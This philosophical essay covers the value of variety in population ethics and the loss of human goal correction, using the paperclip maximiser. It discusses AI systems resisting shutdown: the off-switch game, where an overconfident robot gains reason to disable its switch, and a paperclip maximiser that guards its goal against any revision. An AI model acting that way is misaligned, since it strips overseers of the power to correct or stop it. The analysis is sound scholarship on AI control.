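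Paolo Lammens, another commenter on the MacAskill announcement, doubts that anyone can really imagine never getting bored. He thinks people bring ordinary boredom back into the thought experiment, and that this fully explains their intuitions about it. *Population ethics and the value of variety*, an online essay, uses cases of amnesia instead. Eating the same ice cream twice, with amnesia in between, seems about twice as good as eating it once. But a musician who wrote a song, forgot it and wrote the same song again would have suffered something dreadful. On this view, variety matters a great deal for creative work but hardly at all for simple pleasures.

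Two replies to that essay show problems with comparing lives to worlds. The first is that people value sameness in parts of their lives, such as keeping one religion, so the same reasoning would favour a world where everyone shares a religion. The second is that if rescuers could save either eleven identical people or ten different ones, the eleven could point out that there is one more of them. A person who relives the same year eleven times has reason to feel cheated, but each of the eleven copies has only one life and wants to keep it.

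MacAskill's third argument is that some things seem to gain value from existing at all. The first carving of Michelangelo's *David* was worth more than any replica, and reaching the South Pole for the first time was a greater achievement than reaching it for the thousandth. Perhaps the same is true of experiences. JKM is unmoved by this too, and gives the example of a polar bear walking a route no bear has walked before, which affects nobody's welfare. MacAskill's examples also involve more than novelty, since Michelangelo needed more skill and imagination than someone who makes a cast of his statue.

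The last argument is that a theory on which variety has value can solve several old problems about large populations. This argument depends on the details of the theory, which MacAskill developed with Christian Tarsney.

### Explaining the preference away

A sceptic can accept that people prefer Variety but deny that variety has final value. It may be valuable only as a means, because different people make different discoveries and a varied society is less likely to fall to a single disease or mistake. Or it may be a hedge, because nobody knows for certain which experiences are best and a varied future is more likely to include some of them.

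MacAskill accepts that variety is useful in both ways, but says Homogeneity still seems worse to him after allowing for them. This reply will not persuade someone who thinks his intuition is a habit from ordinary life, where variety is nearly always useful. Lammens adds that if sameness makes people less happy, their welfare levels already include that effect, so counting it separately would be double counting.

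The Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* defends a stronger version of the view that variety is valuable as a means. It draws on John Stuart Mill's argument that people learn which lives are good by trying them, in what he called experiments in living, and on Karl Popper's point that nobody can know today what people will discover only tomorrow. On this account, the designer of a monoculture is wrong to claim to know which life to copy. That is a good reason not to build a monoculture, but it leaves open what we should think of one whose designer really had found the best life. We need to consider that case to separate variety's final value from its instrumental value.

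### The Saturation View

Theories that count only welfare treat the billionth copy of an experience as worth as much as the first. The Saturation View gives later copies less weight. MacAskill explains it with a colour wheel in a dark room, where each point on the wheel stands for a possible type of experience and similar types lie close together. Each good experience sends more current to the lamps above its point and the neighbouring points. Each extra bit of current adds less brightness than the last, and no point can become brighter than a fixed limit. The best world is the one that lights up the most of the wheel.

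In the formal version, every experience has a type and a level of welfare. A measure of distance records how similar two types are. An experience adds intensity at its own type in proportion to its welfare, and adds less at types further away, until at some distance it adds nothing. A function φ turns the total intensity at each point into illumination. This function always rises, gets flatter as it rises and never exceeds 1. Good and bad experiences have separate intensities, I⁺ and I⁻, and the value of a world is

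V = ∫ C(s) φ(I⁺(s)) dμ(s) − ∫ C(s) φ(I⁻(s)) dμ(s)

Here s ranges over all the types, μ measures how large each region of types is, and C(s) is the most value that type s can contribute. The total of C over all the types is finite, so there is a limit to how good a world can be, which matters later for the size of the loss.

Welfare is not part of an experience's type, so making somebody happier does not by itself add variety. On this view, the proof's first step holds, because raising everyone in Variety to level 10 does not change their types of experience. The second step fails because Variety* and Homogeneity have the same welfare levels but different types of experience.

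Copies still have value on the Saturation View. MacAskill says a second blissful person adds almost as much as the first, whether or not the two are exactly alike, and the value of each addition declines only gradually as near-copies accumulate. He contrasts this with Scott Alexander's story "Answer to Job", in which God explains that two people in identical perfect bliss are really one person. A copy would then add nothing, but a copy with one background colour changed would add as much as a whole new person. Bostrom explored the underlying idea in a 2006 paper and argued against it.

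### A world of nine cells

MacAskill illustrates the view with a grid of three cells by three. The eight outer cells are types of strongly good or strongly bad experience. The centre cell is a type whose welfare is always close to zero, between −0.01 and 0.01. An experience of an outer type divides its intensity equally between its own cell and every cell that touches it, including diagonally. A corner type therefore reaches four cells, and a type in the middle of an edge reaches six. The centre type reaches only its own cell. The function is

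φ(x) = x / (x + 1)

One unit of intensity gives a cell half its maximum brightness and three units give it three quarters, but no amount brings it to full brightness. In a world with no suffering, the total value is the sum of the nine cells' brightness.

Suppose a civilisation can produce 900 units of welfare. If all of it goes to one edge type, six cells receive 150 units each, and the value is 6 × 150/151, or about 5.96. If the civilisation divides the welfare evenly among the eight outer types, each corner cell receives about 65.6 units, each edge cell 112.5 and the centre 187.5, and the value is about 8.90. MacAskill gives only the upper limits, 6 and 9; the other figures are calculated from his rules.

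| Total welfare | One edge type | Even spread over eight outer types |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| 9 | 3.60 | 4.35 |
| 900 | 5.96 | 8.90 |
| Limit | 6 | 9 |

Variety makes hardly any difference when the world contains little welfare, because no cell holds enough for the curve to flatten much. When there is a lot of welfare, variety adds more value than any further welfare of the same type could. For example, 20 units spread evenly have a value of about 6.04, which is more than any amount of a single type can reach.

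The grid also shows how the view handles an old problem for the total view, which Derek Parfit named the Repugnant Conclusion. If only the sum of welfare matters, for any population of excellent lives, some far larger population of lives barely worth living is better. In the nine-cell world, barely good experiences can light only the centre, so no number of them can raise the value above 1.

### How much a monoculture would lose

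In the toy model, the best monoculture can reach almost two thirds of the highest possible value. But MacAskill thinks that a realistic grid would need at least trillions of trillions of cells, and that each type would light only a tiny part of it. The best monoculture would then reach a minute fraction of the possible value. On these assumptions, Yudkowsky's harsh judgement of the mind without boredom looks about right, at least compared with the best possible outcome.

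Many futures that people would welcome would also fall far short by that standard. MacAskill gives the example of a future full of joyful and very different lives, all recognisably descended from ours. If human-like lives occupy only a small part of the landscape, this future too would miss most of the possible value, because it would contain no truly alien forms of life. A person can regret what was left out without thinking the future bad. A universe of copied bliss might likewise be far better than today's world.

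A monoculture could also arise without a machine that has a strange goal. MacAskill imagines a future in which everyone chooses the best life available to them, and their choices converge on the same one. Each choice is reasonable, but they may all find the resulting world too uniform. They might prefer an agreement under which different groups live in different ways.

### Better for whom?

The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that moving from Homogeneity to Variety makes somebody's life worse without improving anyone's, since nobody benefits from the universe's greater variety.

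The nine-cell world illustrates the objection. Suppose two people each have 6 units of welfare. The value of the world is 4 if their experiences are of the same edge type and 5 if they are of types on opposite edges. If the two people with the same type had 12 units each, the value of their world would rise only to 4.8. The varied world would still rank higher, although both people would be twice as well off in the other one. The example exaggerates the effect, since in the version MacAskill prefers, value grows almost in proportion to welfare until the number of near-copies is very large. But the same thing can happen in that version if the population is big enough.

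MacAskill replies first that the value of variety was always a claim about the pattern of value in the world, not about what is good for each person. Anyone who rules out such claims, he says, must also deny that art, knowledge or the natural environment has value apart from its effect on welfare. Second, he returns to the example of a single life. If you choose a varied life over your best moment repeated, your self on a particular Tuesday could complain of missing the best moment, but would be overlooking the value of the life as a whole. This reply works only if the boundaries between people matter no more than the boundaries between days. Many people think they matter more, because your Tuesday self and your Wednesday self share a life in a way that you and a stranger do not.

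*The Reified Referent* (2026), an essay that develops Thornley's objection, describes a case without even differences in welfare. Two people sit in sealed rooms and will never learn of each other. In one world, the first has a massage and the second eats a wonderful meal. In the other, both eat the meal. Every experience is equally good. The Saturation View ranks the first world higher, yet neither person would have any reason to switch. According to the essay, the ranking makes sense only if we imagine an observer watching both rooms who prefers the mixture, and no such observer exists.

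The essay acknowledges that adding up welfare also seems to require a view from outside, since nobody experiences the total. It answers that an accountant who adds up welfare only counts other people's votes, whereas one who rewards variety casts a vote of his own. A commenter replies that the accountant also chooses to add the votes rather than combine them some other way. So the essay's objection to valuing variety does not show that adding up welfare is neutral. It does show that a supporter of variety has to accept that one world can be better than another without being better for anyone in it.

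### Distant lives

If the thousandth copy of a life is worth less than the first, the value of your life depends on whether similar lives exist elsewhere. In the nine-cell world, a person with 6 units of welfare of an edge type adds 3 to the value of an empty world, but only about 0.00026 to a world that already holds 900 units of that type.

Philosophers call a theory separable if which option is better never depends on people the choice doesn't affect. The total view is separable, but the average view isn't, because the welfare of the ancient Egyptians helps determine whether a new child would raise or lower the average. In *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies*, Tarsney, Geruso and Spears (2023) criticise another theory on similar grounds, objecting that it lets the value of adding a life depend on "other, intuitively irrelevant lives".

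MacAskill accepts that the Saturation View is not separable and argues that no theory that values variety could be, because variety is a relation between lives. He thinks his view's non-separability is milder than most. Ancient Egyptians or distant aliens affect the value of creating new lives only if their experiences resemble those we might create and they exist in enormous numbers. He finds it natural to think that if trillions of perfect replicas of Egyptian society had already existed, another would be less worthwhile than something new. He compares the total view to Newton's physics, which is accurate enough under normal conditions but fails in extreme ones.

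Tobias Häberli, commenting on the MacAskill announcement, objects that the Repugnant Conclusion also concerns enormous populations, so defenders of a theory can't count avoiding it as an advantage while dismissing the theory's own strange results as too unusual to matter. He adds that we probably can't find out whether distant aliens have experiences like ours, although on this view the answer could radically change how much our actions matter.

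An infinite universe makes the problem worse. If it is varied enough, every type of good experience may already exist infinitely many times. Every point on the wheel would then be at full intensity, and nothing anyone did could make the world better. MacAskill can accept that result, but he leans towards measuring intensity with hyperreal numbers, which extend the ordinary numbers to include infinitely large and infinitely small ones. Another good life would still improve the world by an infinitely small amount.

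### Who draws the map?

The verdicts depend on which types count as similar, how far each one's light reaches and how much each region can contribute. MacAskill says these should be understood, for now, as "mathematical structures that generate the axiology we want". The Cosmos Institute objects that when a theorist chooses these structures to match his own intuitions, the calculation can only return those intuitions.

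The most suspect assumption is the one that avoids the Repugnant Conclusion. In the toy model, barely good experiences have one cell out of nine. In the full theory, MacAskill assumes that they can cover only a limited part of the landscape. Lammens calls this an ad hoc patch, since barely good lives might be just as varied as excellent ones, or more so. A life could contain every kind of joy and almost as much misery, and be barely worth living. A comment on the Effective Altruism Forum's page for *The Saturation View* adds that if minds can have arbitrarily complicated experiences, there might be enough different lives of this mixed kind to bring the Repugnant Conclusion back.

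MacAskill offers two defences. The first is that the map is meant to show which variety is worth having, not to describe a fact of nature, and our dislike of the Repugnant Conclusion is evidence about which variety that is. The second is that some kinds of experience, such as creative insight, are never barely good, while he sees no reason to think that many kinds are only ever barely good. This second defence works best if the theory counts single experiences instead of whole lives, as he prefers. But then a huge population of lives that mix great joy with great misery can outrank a smaller population of excellent lives. He says that this version of the conclusion does not seem repugnant to him.

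Ethicists often adjust a theory until it fits their considered judgements, and the total view also owes much of its appeal to intuitions about simple cases. But a theory built this way gives little independent support to the intuitions that went into it. MacAskill's fourth argument, that valuing variety solves other problems, is therefore weaker than it first appears, because the solution to the Repugnant Conclusion needs the assumption about barely good experiences as well as the value of variety. Someone can think a monoculture would be a great loss without accepting his map.

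### Very bad worlds

If suffering saturates in the same way as happiness, adding more of one kind makes almost no difference to the value of a world that already contains a great deal of it. In a nine-cell world that contains only 900 units of suffering of one edge type, adding a person with 6 more units of the same suffering lowers the value by about 0.00026. Adding one barely good experience, with a welfare of 0.005, raises it by about 0.005. Doing both would therefore count as an improvement, even though the added person's pain is no easier to bear because others have already suffered. MacAskill calls this the cheap suffering problem.

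The view also implies that, for the same total suffering, a hell with many different tortures is worse than one where everyone suffers the same torture. MacAskill weakly shares that intuition, but many of his critics do not. He suggests that they could treat all bad experiences as a single type. This would remove the preference for uniform hells, but additional suffering would still count for little.

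The obvious remedy, letting happiness saturate while suffering adds up without limit, means that enough suffering could outweigh any possible amount of good, and a minute chance of that much suffering would dominate every decision. MacAskill gives the example of a choice between a billion galaxies of suffering and a billion billion galaxies of bliss, where the bliss comes with an almost infinitely small chance that the universe will also contain a vast number of lives only just worse than nothing. If that number is large enough, the theory implies that we should choose the suffering.

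MacAskill prefers to limit both goodness and badness, and to set the limit on badness so high that further suffering could count for little only among astronomical numbers of near-copies. He also argues that any theory with a limit on badness will face similar cases if it requires maximising expected value. He may well be right, but that doesn't make the implication easier to accept, and he regards the treatment of very bad worlds as the strongest argument against his view.

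## What is lost when nobody is left to correct the goal?

People disagree about what a good future should contain, including whether variety matters for its own sake. They don't have to settle these questions in advance as long as somebody can still change course. They can try one way of living, discover its drawbacks and try another. A paperclip maximiser would end this process along with the people who carry it on.

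After a paperclip catastrophe, a powerful process would carry on towards a goal that no one could revise, and any other intelligent species in its path would be as helpless as we were. An asteroid that killed everyone would also leave nobody to correct anything, but it would leave no such process running.

### Two kinds of feedback

In a feedback loop, the result of a system's action affects what it does next. A thermostat set to 68°F turns the heating on when it measures a room at 64°F, and turns it off when the room reaches 68°F. This closes the gap between the measured temperature and the temperature on the dial, which engineers call the set point, but nothing in the loop changes the set point itself. If 68°F is too warm for someone trying to sleep, the thermostat will keep the room at 68°F until that person changes the setting.

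In *Organizational Learning and Management Information Systems* (1982), the organisational theorist Chris Argyris uses the thermostat to distinguish two kinds of learning. Single-loop learning corrects errors without questioning the underlying programme, as the thermostat does, while double-loop learning questions the programme itself, as the sleeper does. Goal correction, meaning feedback that can change the goal and not just steer towards it, is double-loop learning.

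Argyris thought nearly all learning in organisations is single-loop. Budgets, audits and quality checks help people meet their targets, and most organisations suppress questions about the targets without realising it. At one large newspaper, the top managers treated their dealings with each other as contests to win. They believed a clearer structure and a tighter financial information system would reduce the rivalry. A year after they got both, some errors had disappeared, but the difficult ones were hidden inside the financial system, and the managers admitted the rivalry had become harder to deal with. This is one consultant's account of one company, but it illustrates how getting better at hitting a target can make it harder to ask whether the target is right.

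A paperclip maximiser has no set point at which it stops, but its goal plays the same part as the number on a thermostat's dial. The machine would be very good at single-loop learning. If its wire kept snapping, it would find out why, and if it ran short of steel, it would switch to another metal. It could revise its beliefs, its methods and even its own design. But it would resist any change to its goal, since any other goal would mean fewer paperclips. Greater intelligence would make it better at single-loop learning and also at preventing the double-loop learning that could change its goal.

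### Wiener's warning

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication, saw this danger early. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), he described draughts-playing machines that could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of practice. He rejected the common and comforting belief that people can always intervene in what a machine does because they made it. He wrote that people might in principle be able to understand anything a machine does, but only long after it has finished.

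Norbert Wiener's "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation" describes human action as dependent on feedback, and compares a person in charge of a very fast machine to a patient with locomotor ataxia. The patient's muscles may be sound, but he can't stand up because he doesn't get proper feedback about their position. Correcting a machine therefore requires both information and the power to act on it, in time. A factory that automatically makes as many bottles as it can might bankrupt its owner before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

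Wiener warned that if we use a machine that we cannot effectively interfere with once it has started, we had better be sure that its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it". The condition matters as much as the warning, because people who can still intervene can limit the damage from a wrong purpose. In Wiener's example, a factory programmed to maximize production could make so many unsalable bottles that its owner goes bankrupt. Even bankruptcy is a crude form of correction, because suppliers stop delivering and creditors close the factory. A machine that mines its own metal and sells to nobody has no creditors to shut it down.

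Wiener also compared the problem to slavery. He thought slavery was self-contradictory as well as cruel, because the owner wants a slave who is both intelligent and subservient, and complete intelligence is incompatible with complete subservience. A machine clever enough to be useful might likewise be too clever to control.

### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), the computer scientists Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues looked for a way round this by asking when a machine would have its own reason to let people stop it. In their game, a robot's only aim is to do what is best for a particular person, but it doesn't know for certain what that is. It can carry out an act it is considering, switch itself off, or propose the act and wait for the person to allow it or press the off switch. Switching off has a value of 0.

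Suppose that the act is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. The expected values are:

- acting at once: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4
- waiting for a person who knows which it is: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

Acting looks worthwhile on average, but waiting is twice as good. The whole difference comes from the one case in five where the person presses the switch and avoids a loss of 20.

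Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this holds in general. If the person always allows acts that are good for them and stops the others, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the act could be good or bad for the person. This is because the robot learns from the person's decision, and free information cannot make a sensible decision-maker worse off on average.

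A robot that is already certain learns nothing from the person. If it is sure that the act is worth +10, it expects 10 whether it waits or not. And real people make mistakes, which turns this indifference into a reason to disable the switch. Suppose that the person gives the wrong answer with probability e, whether the act is good or bad. In the example, waiting is then worth

0.8 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.2 × 20 × e = 8 − 12e

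This is more than 4 only if e is less than a third. The table gives the same calculation for more confident robots.

| Robot's confidence that the act is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a perfect judge | Error rate above which waiting no longer pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

As the robot grows more confident, it gains less from human judgement and tolerates fewer human mistakes. A later analysis, *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), likewise concludes that when the human is boundedly rational, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

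A robot would sometimes be right to ignore its off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car's task is clear and the passenger's judgement is poor, so it would be irresponsible to show the toddler an off switch. But an overconfident machine would treat all of us like the toddler and ignore our attempts to switch it off.

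If the designers make the robot more uncertain than its evidence warrants, it becomes less useful, and the loss grows with the number of actions it has to choose between. In the model, the robot does the most good when its uncertainty matches the evidence it has.

The paperclip maximiser fails a more basic condition. The robot in the game cares about the person's good, and so treats the person's decision as evidence. A machine that cares only about paperclips can learn from an engineer that a certain alloy will rust, but it learns nothing about how to get more paperclips from somebody's wish to switch it off. It would treat being switched off as a random event to guard against, like a lightning strike. Making it less certain about its methods wouldn't help. To treat that wish as evidence, it would have to be uncertain whether it should be making paperclips, and regard people as a source of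 information on that question.

### How societies change their minds

An election gives people some of the control over a government that the off switch gives them over a robot. Karl Popper, in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), wanted political thinkers to worry less about who should rule and more about how to stop bad rulers from doing too much damage. Voters who can dismiss a government peacefully don't need to know beforehand which government would be best. John Stuart Mill made a related case for free speech in *On Liberty* (1859). He argued that people can correct their mistakes through discussion and experience, and that silencing a critic means assuming that you cannot be wrong.

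In *The Epistemology of Democracy* (2006), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson compares three models of how a society learns. The first is the Condorcet jury theorem, which holds that if voters judge independently and each is more likely than not to be right, the majority is more likely to be right as the group grows. If each voter is right 60 per cent of the time, a majority of three is right about 65 per cent of the time, and the majority of a very large crowd is almost always right. The second is a theorem that a varied group can solve problems better than a group of the ablest individuals. Anderson prefers the third model, from the philosopher John Dewey, who treated democracy as a way of running experiments. People with different experiences discuss a policy, vote on it, live with the results and then complain, protest or vote again.

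Of the three models, only Dewey's properly accounts for what happens after the vote, which is when goals are corrected. It also explains why leaving people out makes a society stupider as well as less fair. Anderson's example is community forestry groups in South Asia, which learn less than they could because they suppress women's participation. A committee that never hears from the people who gather firewood may not find out that its rules leave them without any.

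### The case of slavery

During the nineteenth century, nearly the whole world came to agree that people have a right not to be enslaved. Most people now think humanity learned something. Anderson (2013), in *The Social Epistemology of Morality*, asks how we could know this without assuming that our present beliefs are right, since a slaveholder could equally have called the spread of slavery progress.

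Anderson (2023), in *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, judges a change in norms by the process that produced it. If a society changed its norms by a method that generally uncovers mistakes, that is some reason to think the new norms are better. She names two such methods, reducing bias and what Mill called experiments in living.

Argument alone seems to have done much less. In work on American abolitionism, Anderson (2015) found that traditional moral arguments, including the Golden Rule, largely failed to overcome biases rooted in racism and inequality. A slaveholder who had convinced himself that Black people were better off enslaved could sincerely apply the Golden Rule without changing how he acted.

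The people harmed by slavery helped to correct it, and they continued to do so after emancipation, when Haiti, Jamaica and the United States had to work out what free labour would mean in practice. According to Anderson's *The Quest for Free Labor* (2014), freed people's disputes over the terms of free labour were critical in shaping how their societies understood freedom. If former owners had set those terms among themselves, the result would probably have been closer to slavery.

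One history is thin evidence for a general theory of moral learning, and other moral changes may have come about differently. The history of slavery also gives little reason to expect correction to come quickly. The historian Christopher Brown told the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours that many civilisations had questioned slavery and slaves had periodically attacked it, but no moral campaign against it had lasted and succeeded before the British one of the 1700s. If abolition had been inevitable, one would expect several independent movements, so Brown concludes that it was contingent. For thousands of years, then, the people who knew best that slavery was wrong had, in Wiener's terms, the information but not the power to change it.

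### Why institutions listen

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. These systems also run on human work and cooperation, so they would fail if they neglected people too badly. Kulveit and colleagues think we underestimate this dependence because we have never seen a society without it.

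Governments have needed taxpayers, officials and soldiers. The need for skilled workers and willing armies gave rulers a reason to pay for schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police officers, who can refuse an order or stand aside during an uprising. In the American economy, consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending and workers receive about 60 per cent of income, so businesses do well by selling people what they want.

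If AI systems gradually took over most of the work people do now, most income would no longer go to workers. Governments would depend on taxes from AI companies, and automated police would not refuse orders. People could still vote and complain, but leaders would lose less by ignoring them. This could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked. Firms or countries that kept humans in charge might lose out to those that didn't.

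Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income would shift the problem rather than solve it. People would keep their buying power, but they would depend on a state that no longer depended on them.

The best evidence for this argument comes from rentier states, which live on oil or similar income instead of taxes and tend to be less answerable to their citizens. Norway is one exception. It was a well-established democracy when it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that good institutions can outlast the dependence that helped to create them. Dependence also protects people only if they can withhold what others need from them. Slaveholders badly needed slaves' labour, yet did not serve their interests. The argument is therefore more convincing as an account of one support for human influence than as a prediction that influence will vanish when that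 support goes.

In Bostrom's scenario, people lose the power to correct the machine at about the time they die. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, people could lose it much earlier, while everyone is still alive and can see that something is going wrong.

### What correction is worth

A small model shows how much depends on keeping correction possible. Suppose that the values governing a civilisation are either right or wrong. In each period, perhaps a generation, people correct wrong values with probability c, and right values become corrupted with probability d. If p is the chance that the values are right now, the chance that they will be right in the next period is

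p′ = p(1 − d) + (1 − p)c

In the long run, corruption and correction balance, so pd = (1 − p)c. Solving for p gives

p = c / (c + d)

| Correction rate (c) | Corruption rate (d) | Long-run chance of right values |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 0.83 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 |
| 2% | 10% | 0.17 |
| 0% | 2% | 0 |
| 0% | 0% | Same as at the start |

When both rates are above zero, the values a civilisation starts with eventually stop mattering. With the rates in the top row, a civilisation that starts with the wrong values has a 60 per cent chance of having the right ones after 10 periods and a 77 per cent chance after 20. When the two rates are equal, the long-run chance of having the right values is one half, whether both rates are 10 per cent or 1 per cent.

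The bottom row represents value lock-in. Somebody fixes today's values for good, perhaps with technology that could preserve them for millions of years, so their chance of being right stays what it is now. In the long run, this is better than leaving values open to change only if that chance is greater than c/(c + d). With c at 10 per cent and d at 2 per cent, we would have to be more than 83 per cent sure that today's values are right. Most people in societies that kept slaves would have said they were that sure of their own values, as plenty of people would today, and values that are wrong rarely feel wrong to those who hold them.

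A paperclip maximiser corresponds to the bottom row with a starting chance of zero. The fourth row describes a society that silences its critics but fails to stop its values from drifting. Even if it begins with the right values, after 35 periods it has slightly less than an even chance of still having them, and it cannot recover them once they are lost.

Someone who doubts that any values are right independently of what people think can take "right" to mean the values people would keep after learning what it is like to live under them, including for those who fare worst. The model works either way, but it is crude, because real values can be partly right and the two rates won't stay constant.

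It also assumes that people can undo every mistake. Suppose, in the top-row case, that in each period with wrong values there is also a 1 per cent chance that someone makes them permanent. A civilisation that starts with the right values will then be stuck with the wrong ones after about 650 periods on average. The prospects are better if people sometimes make the right values permanent instead. But people who suspect they might be mistaken have good reason not to make their values permanent, so those keenest to do so may not be the ones whose values we should want to keep.

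### When correction does harm

Feedback can make a goal worse. Kulveit and colleagues point out that societies have taken away property and rights, and turned to genocide, within a few years. In the third row of the table, where corruption is five times as likely as correction, making today's values permanent would be the better choice for anyone who gives them more than a 17 per cent chance of being right.

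The value of correction therefore depends on how people make it. Anderson's emphasis on process helps here, because a regime that bans newspapers and then changes its values has learned nothing from the people it silenced. Constitutions and courts are meant to make corruption harder, but the same rules can obstruct correction. The United States Constitution of 1787 protected the import of slaves until 1808 and forbade amending that protection before then. Nobody has found a rule that blocks only bad changes, and writing one would require already knowing which changes are bad.

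The objection that people might change a machine's goal for the worse doesn't count in favour of the paperclip maximiser, whose goal could hardly get worse by human standards. It matters for goals that are nearly right, where people might be tempted to leave a good machine open to revision by worse people.

### A goal that needs no correction

Even a machine with exactly the right goal might need correcting. In the model, being certain to have the right values is better than having a 0.83 chance of them. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give one reason for correction in a footnote: even a robot that knows precisely what a person wants may lack some fact that the person has, and so choose something disastrous. For example, a medical robot whose only goal was to cure its patient might not know that the patient is allergic to penicillin. The off switch would still be useful in that case, although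 the person would be correcting the robot's beliefs rather than its goal.

If the machine also knew all the facts, the ability to correct it would prevent no mistakes and so would no longer have instrumental value. Some people would still feel that they had lost something, much as a grown woman might resent parents who made every decision for her, even if they always chose what she would have chosen. Anyone who agrees with her would count the loss of self-government as a harm of a paperclip catastrophe, in addition to the disasters that correction could have prevented.

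### Could the machine correct itself?

Perhaps an AI could reflect on its values and improve them without us. Wiener already described machines whose policies improved with learning, and he saw no definite limit to this improvement. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that their result depends on the human being the robot's only source of information about what is good. If the robot could find out another way, it might disable the switch, investigate and then decide. In the numerical example, it would still get 8, with no risk from human error.

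A paperclip maximiser is unlikely to correct its own goal. It might reflect for a million years on what counts as a paperclip or how best to make one, but each conclusion would serve the goal it started with. Bostrom's argument that agents protect their goals doesn't cover an AI with competing aims, such as a human mind has, and that kind of AI might come to see some of its aims as mistakes. So the death of everyone on Earth wouldn't necessarily end all goal correction.

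Such an AI would have no other people around who suffer from its mistakes and can say so. Such people seem to have mattered most in the history of slavery. Several AIs with different outlooks might criticise each other, though a million copies of one AI would share its blind spots. There is already a similar worry about people and language models that learn their opinions from each other, since neither is then an independent check. The AIs would also start from whatever values they happened to have. If one of them eventually decided that killing everyone had been wrong, it could stop making paperclips, but it would have to work out what people had cared about from any records that survived.

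## Does a task still have a point once the people who set it are gone?

People used paperclips to keep papers together, so that somebody could find the papers and read them. By killing everyone to make more paperclips, the machine destroys the only reason anybody had for wanting them, though any surviving records would probably still show what they were for. The catastrophe therefore seems absurd as well as terrible, but it is less clear whether the lost purpose is a further loss or only a striking way of describing the deaths.

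### A chain of means and ends

Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics* begins with chains of purposes. Bridle-making serves riding, riding in war serves strategy, and strategy aims at victory. The higher aim matters more, because people pursue the lower one for its sake. Aristotle argues that we must want something for its own sake, since otherwise the chain would go on for ever and our desire would be "empty and vain". In *Aristotle and Kant on the Source of Value* (1986), the philosopher Christine Korsgaard imagines that the only good life is a doctor's. If the doctors made everyone healthy, life would have no point.

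A chain for paperclips might start with wire. The wire becomes a paperclip, the paperclip keeps a patient's notes together, a nurse finds the right dose in the notes, and the patient recovers and goes home to her family. Only her life at home has final value in this chain. The earlier steps have instrumental value, which they would lose if they no longer led to anything with final value.

Yudkowsky's *Lost Purposes* (2007) describes a similar chain, in which you open your car door to drive to the supermarket and buy chocolate. Suppose the chocolate is worth 10 to you, the effort of the trip is worth −2, and there is a 90 per cent chance that the shop has chocolate. Setting out is then worth 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7. If a neighbour tells you the shop has sold out, setting out is worth −2, and you no longer have a reason to open the car door.

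Yudkowsky thinks people rarely lose track of plans they made themselves, and that the trouble starts when different people are responsible for different steps. He tells of a Soviet shoe factory that beat its quota by making tiny shoes, and another that reported cut but unassembled leather as shoes. Their superiors didn't look too closely because they also wanted to report success. These are anecdotes, but the mechanism is easy to recognise. If an employer pays someone for each car door they open, that person has no reason to care whether the driver ever gets the chocolate they set out to buy.

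In the paperclip story, the chain breaks when the task passes from a person to the machine. The person wants paperclips as a means, and the machine wants them as an end. At first this hardly shows, because both want more paperclips. But if people have D bundles of paper to keep together and there are n paperclips in the world, the number of useful paperclips is only

min(n, D)

If people have ten billion bundles of paper to clip, every paperclip after the ten-billionth is useless even while everyone is alive, though it still raises the machine's score. Once the machine starts turning paper and people into raw material, demand for paperclips falls to zero and the first ten billion become useless too.

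A task doesn't become pointless just because the person who set it dies. If the owner of a paperclip factory dies, offices still need paperclips, and an executor who carries out a dead woman's will may help her children a great deal. A task can still have a point if it serves somebody or protects something the person who set it cared about. A paperclip maximiser that killed everyone would leave nobody for its task to serve.

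The complaint that the machine has missed the point might be about what the instruction meant, what paperclips are for, or where value comes from, and each of these claims needs a different argument.

### What the person meant

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein imagines being asked to show the children a game. He teaches them to gamble with dice, and the person who asked says, "I didn't mean that sort of game." Wittgenstein asks whether that person must have thought of dice, and ruled them out, when giving the order. The person plainly need not have. Similarly, a manager who asks for as many paperclips as possible has never considered having the planet dismantled, yet the request excludes it. We understand such limits because we know roughly why people ask for things.

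If somebody ordered the paperclips, the machine has not done what it was told, however literally it followed the words. This doesn't apply to the other reading of the story, in which training produces the goal by accident, because there was no order for paperclips to misunderstand.

Understanding the order wouldn't make the machine obey it either. A capable AI might know exactly what the manager meant, just as a swindler understands what his victims want, and it might need that knowledge to predict what he would do next. Yudkowsky complains that people who imagine giving wishes to an AI keep adding conditions without asking why the wish seems good to them, or whether the AI would judge it the same way. More conditions may help a listener who shares the purpose and is unsure about the details, but they do much less when the listener doesn't share the purpose and so has no reason to respect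 whatever they leave out.

What the manager meant doesn't determine what the result is worth either. If an eccentric sincerely wanted the whole universe turned into paperclips and had thought through every consequence, the machine would violate no unspoken limit by doing it, but the paperclips would be just as useless.

### What a paperclip is for

We call scissors good for cutting fabric. Korsgaard's *Selections from The Natural History of the Good* (2025) notes that being good for something in this way usually coincides with being good of its kind, but distinguishes both from being good for someone. A good paperclip grips paper without tearing it. On a planet without paper, a paperclip might still be excellent, in that it would grip a page if there were one, but it is no good to anyone.

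If aliens arrived with paper records, they could use a few of the paperclips. So a paperclip is useful only if there is someone to use it, but the user need not be one of the people who first wanted it.

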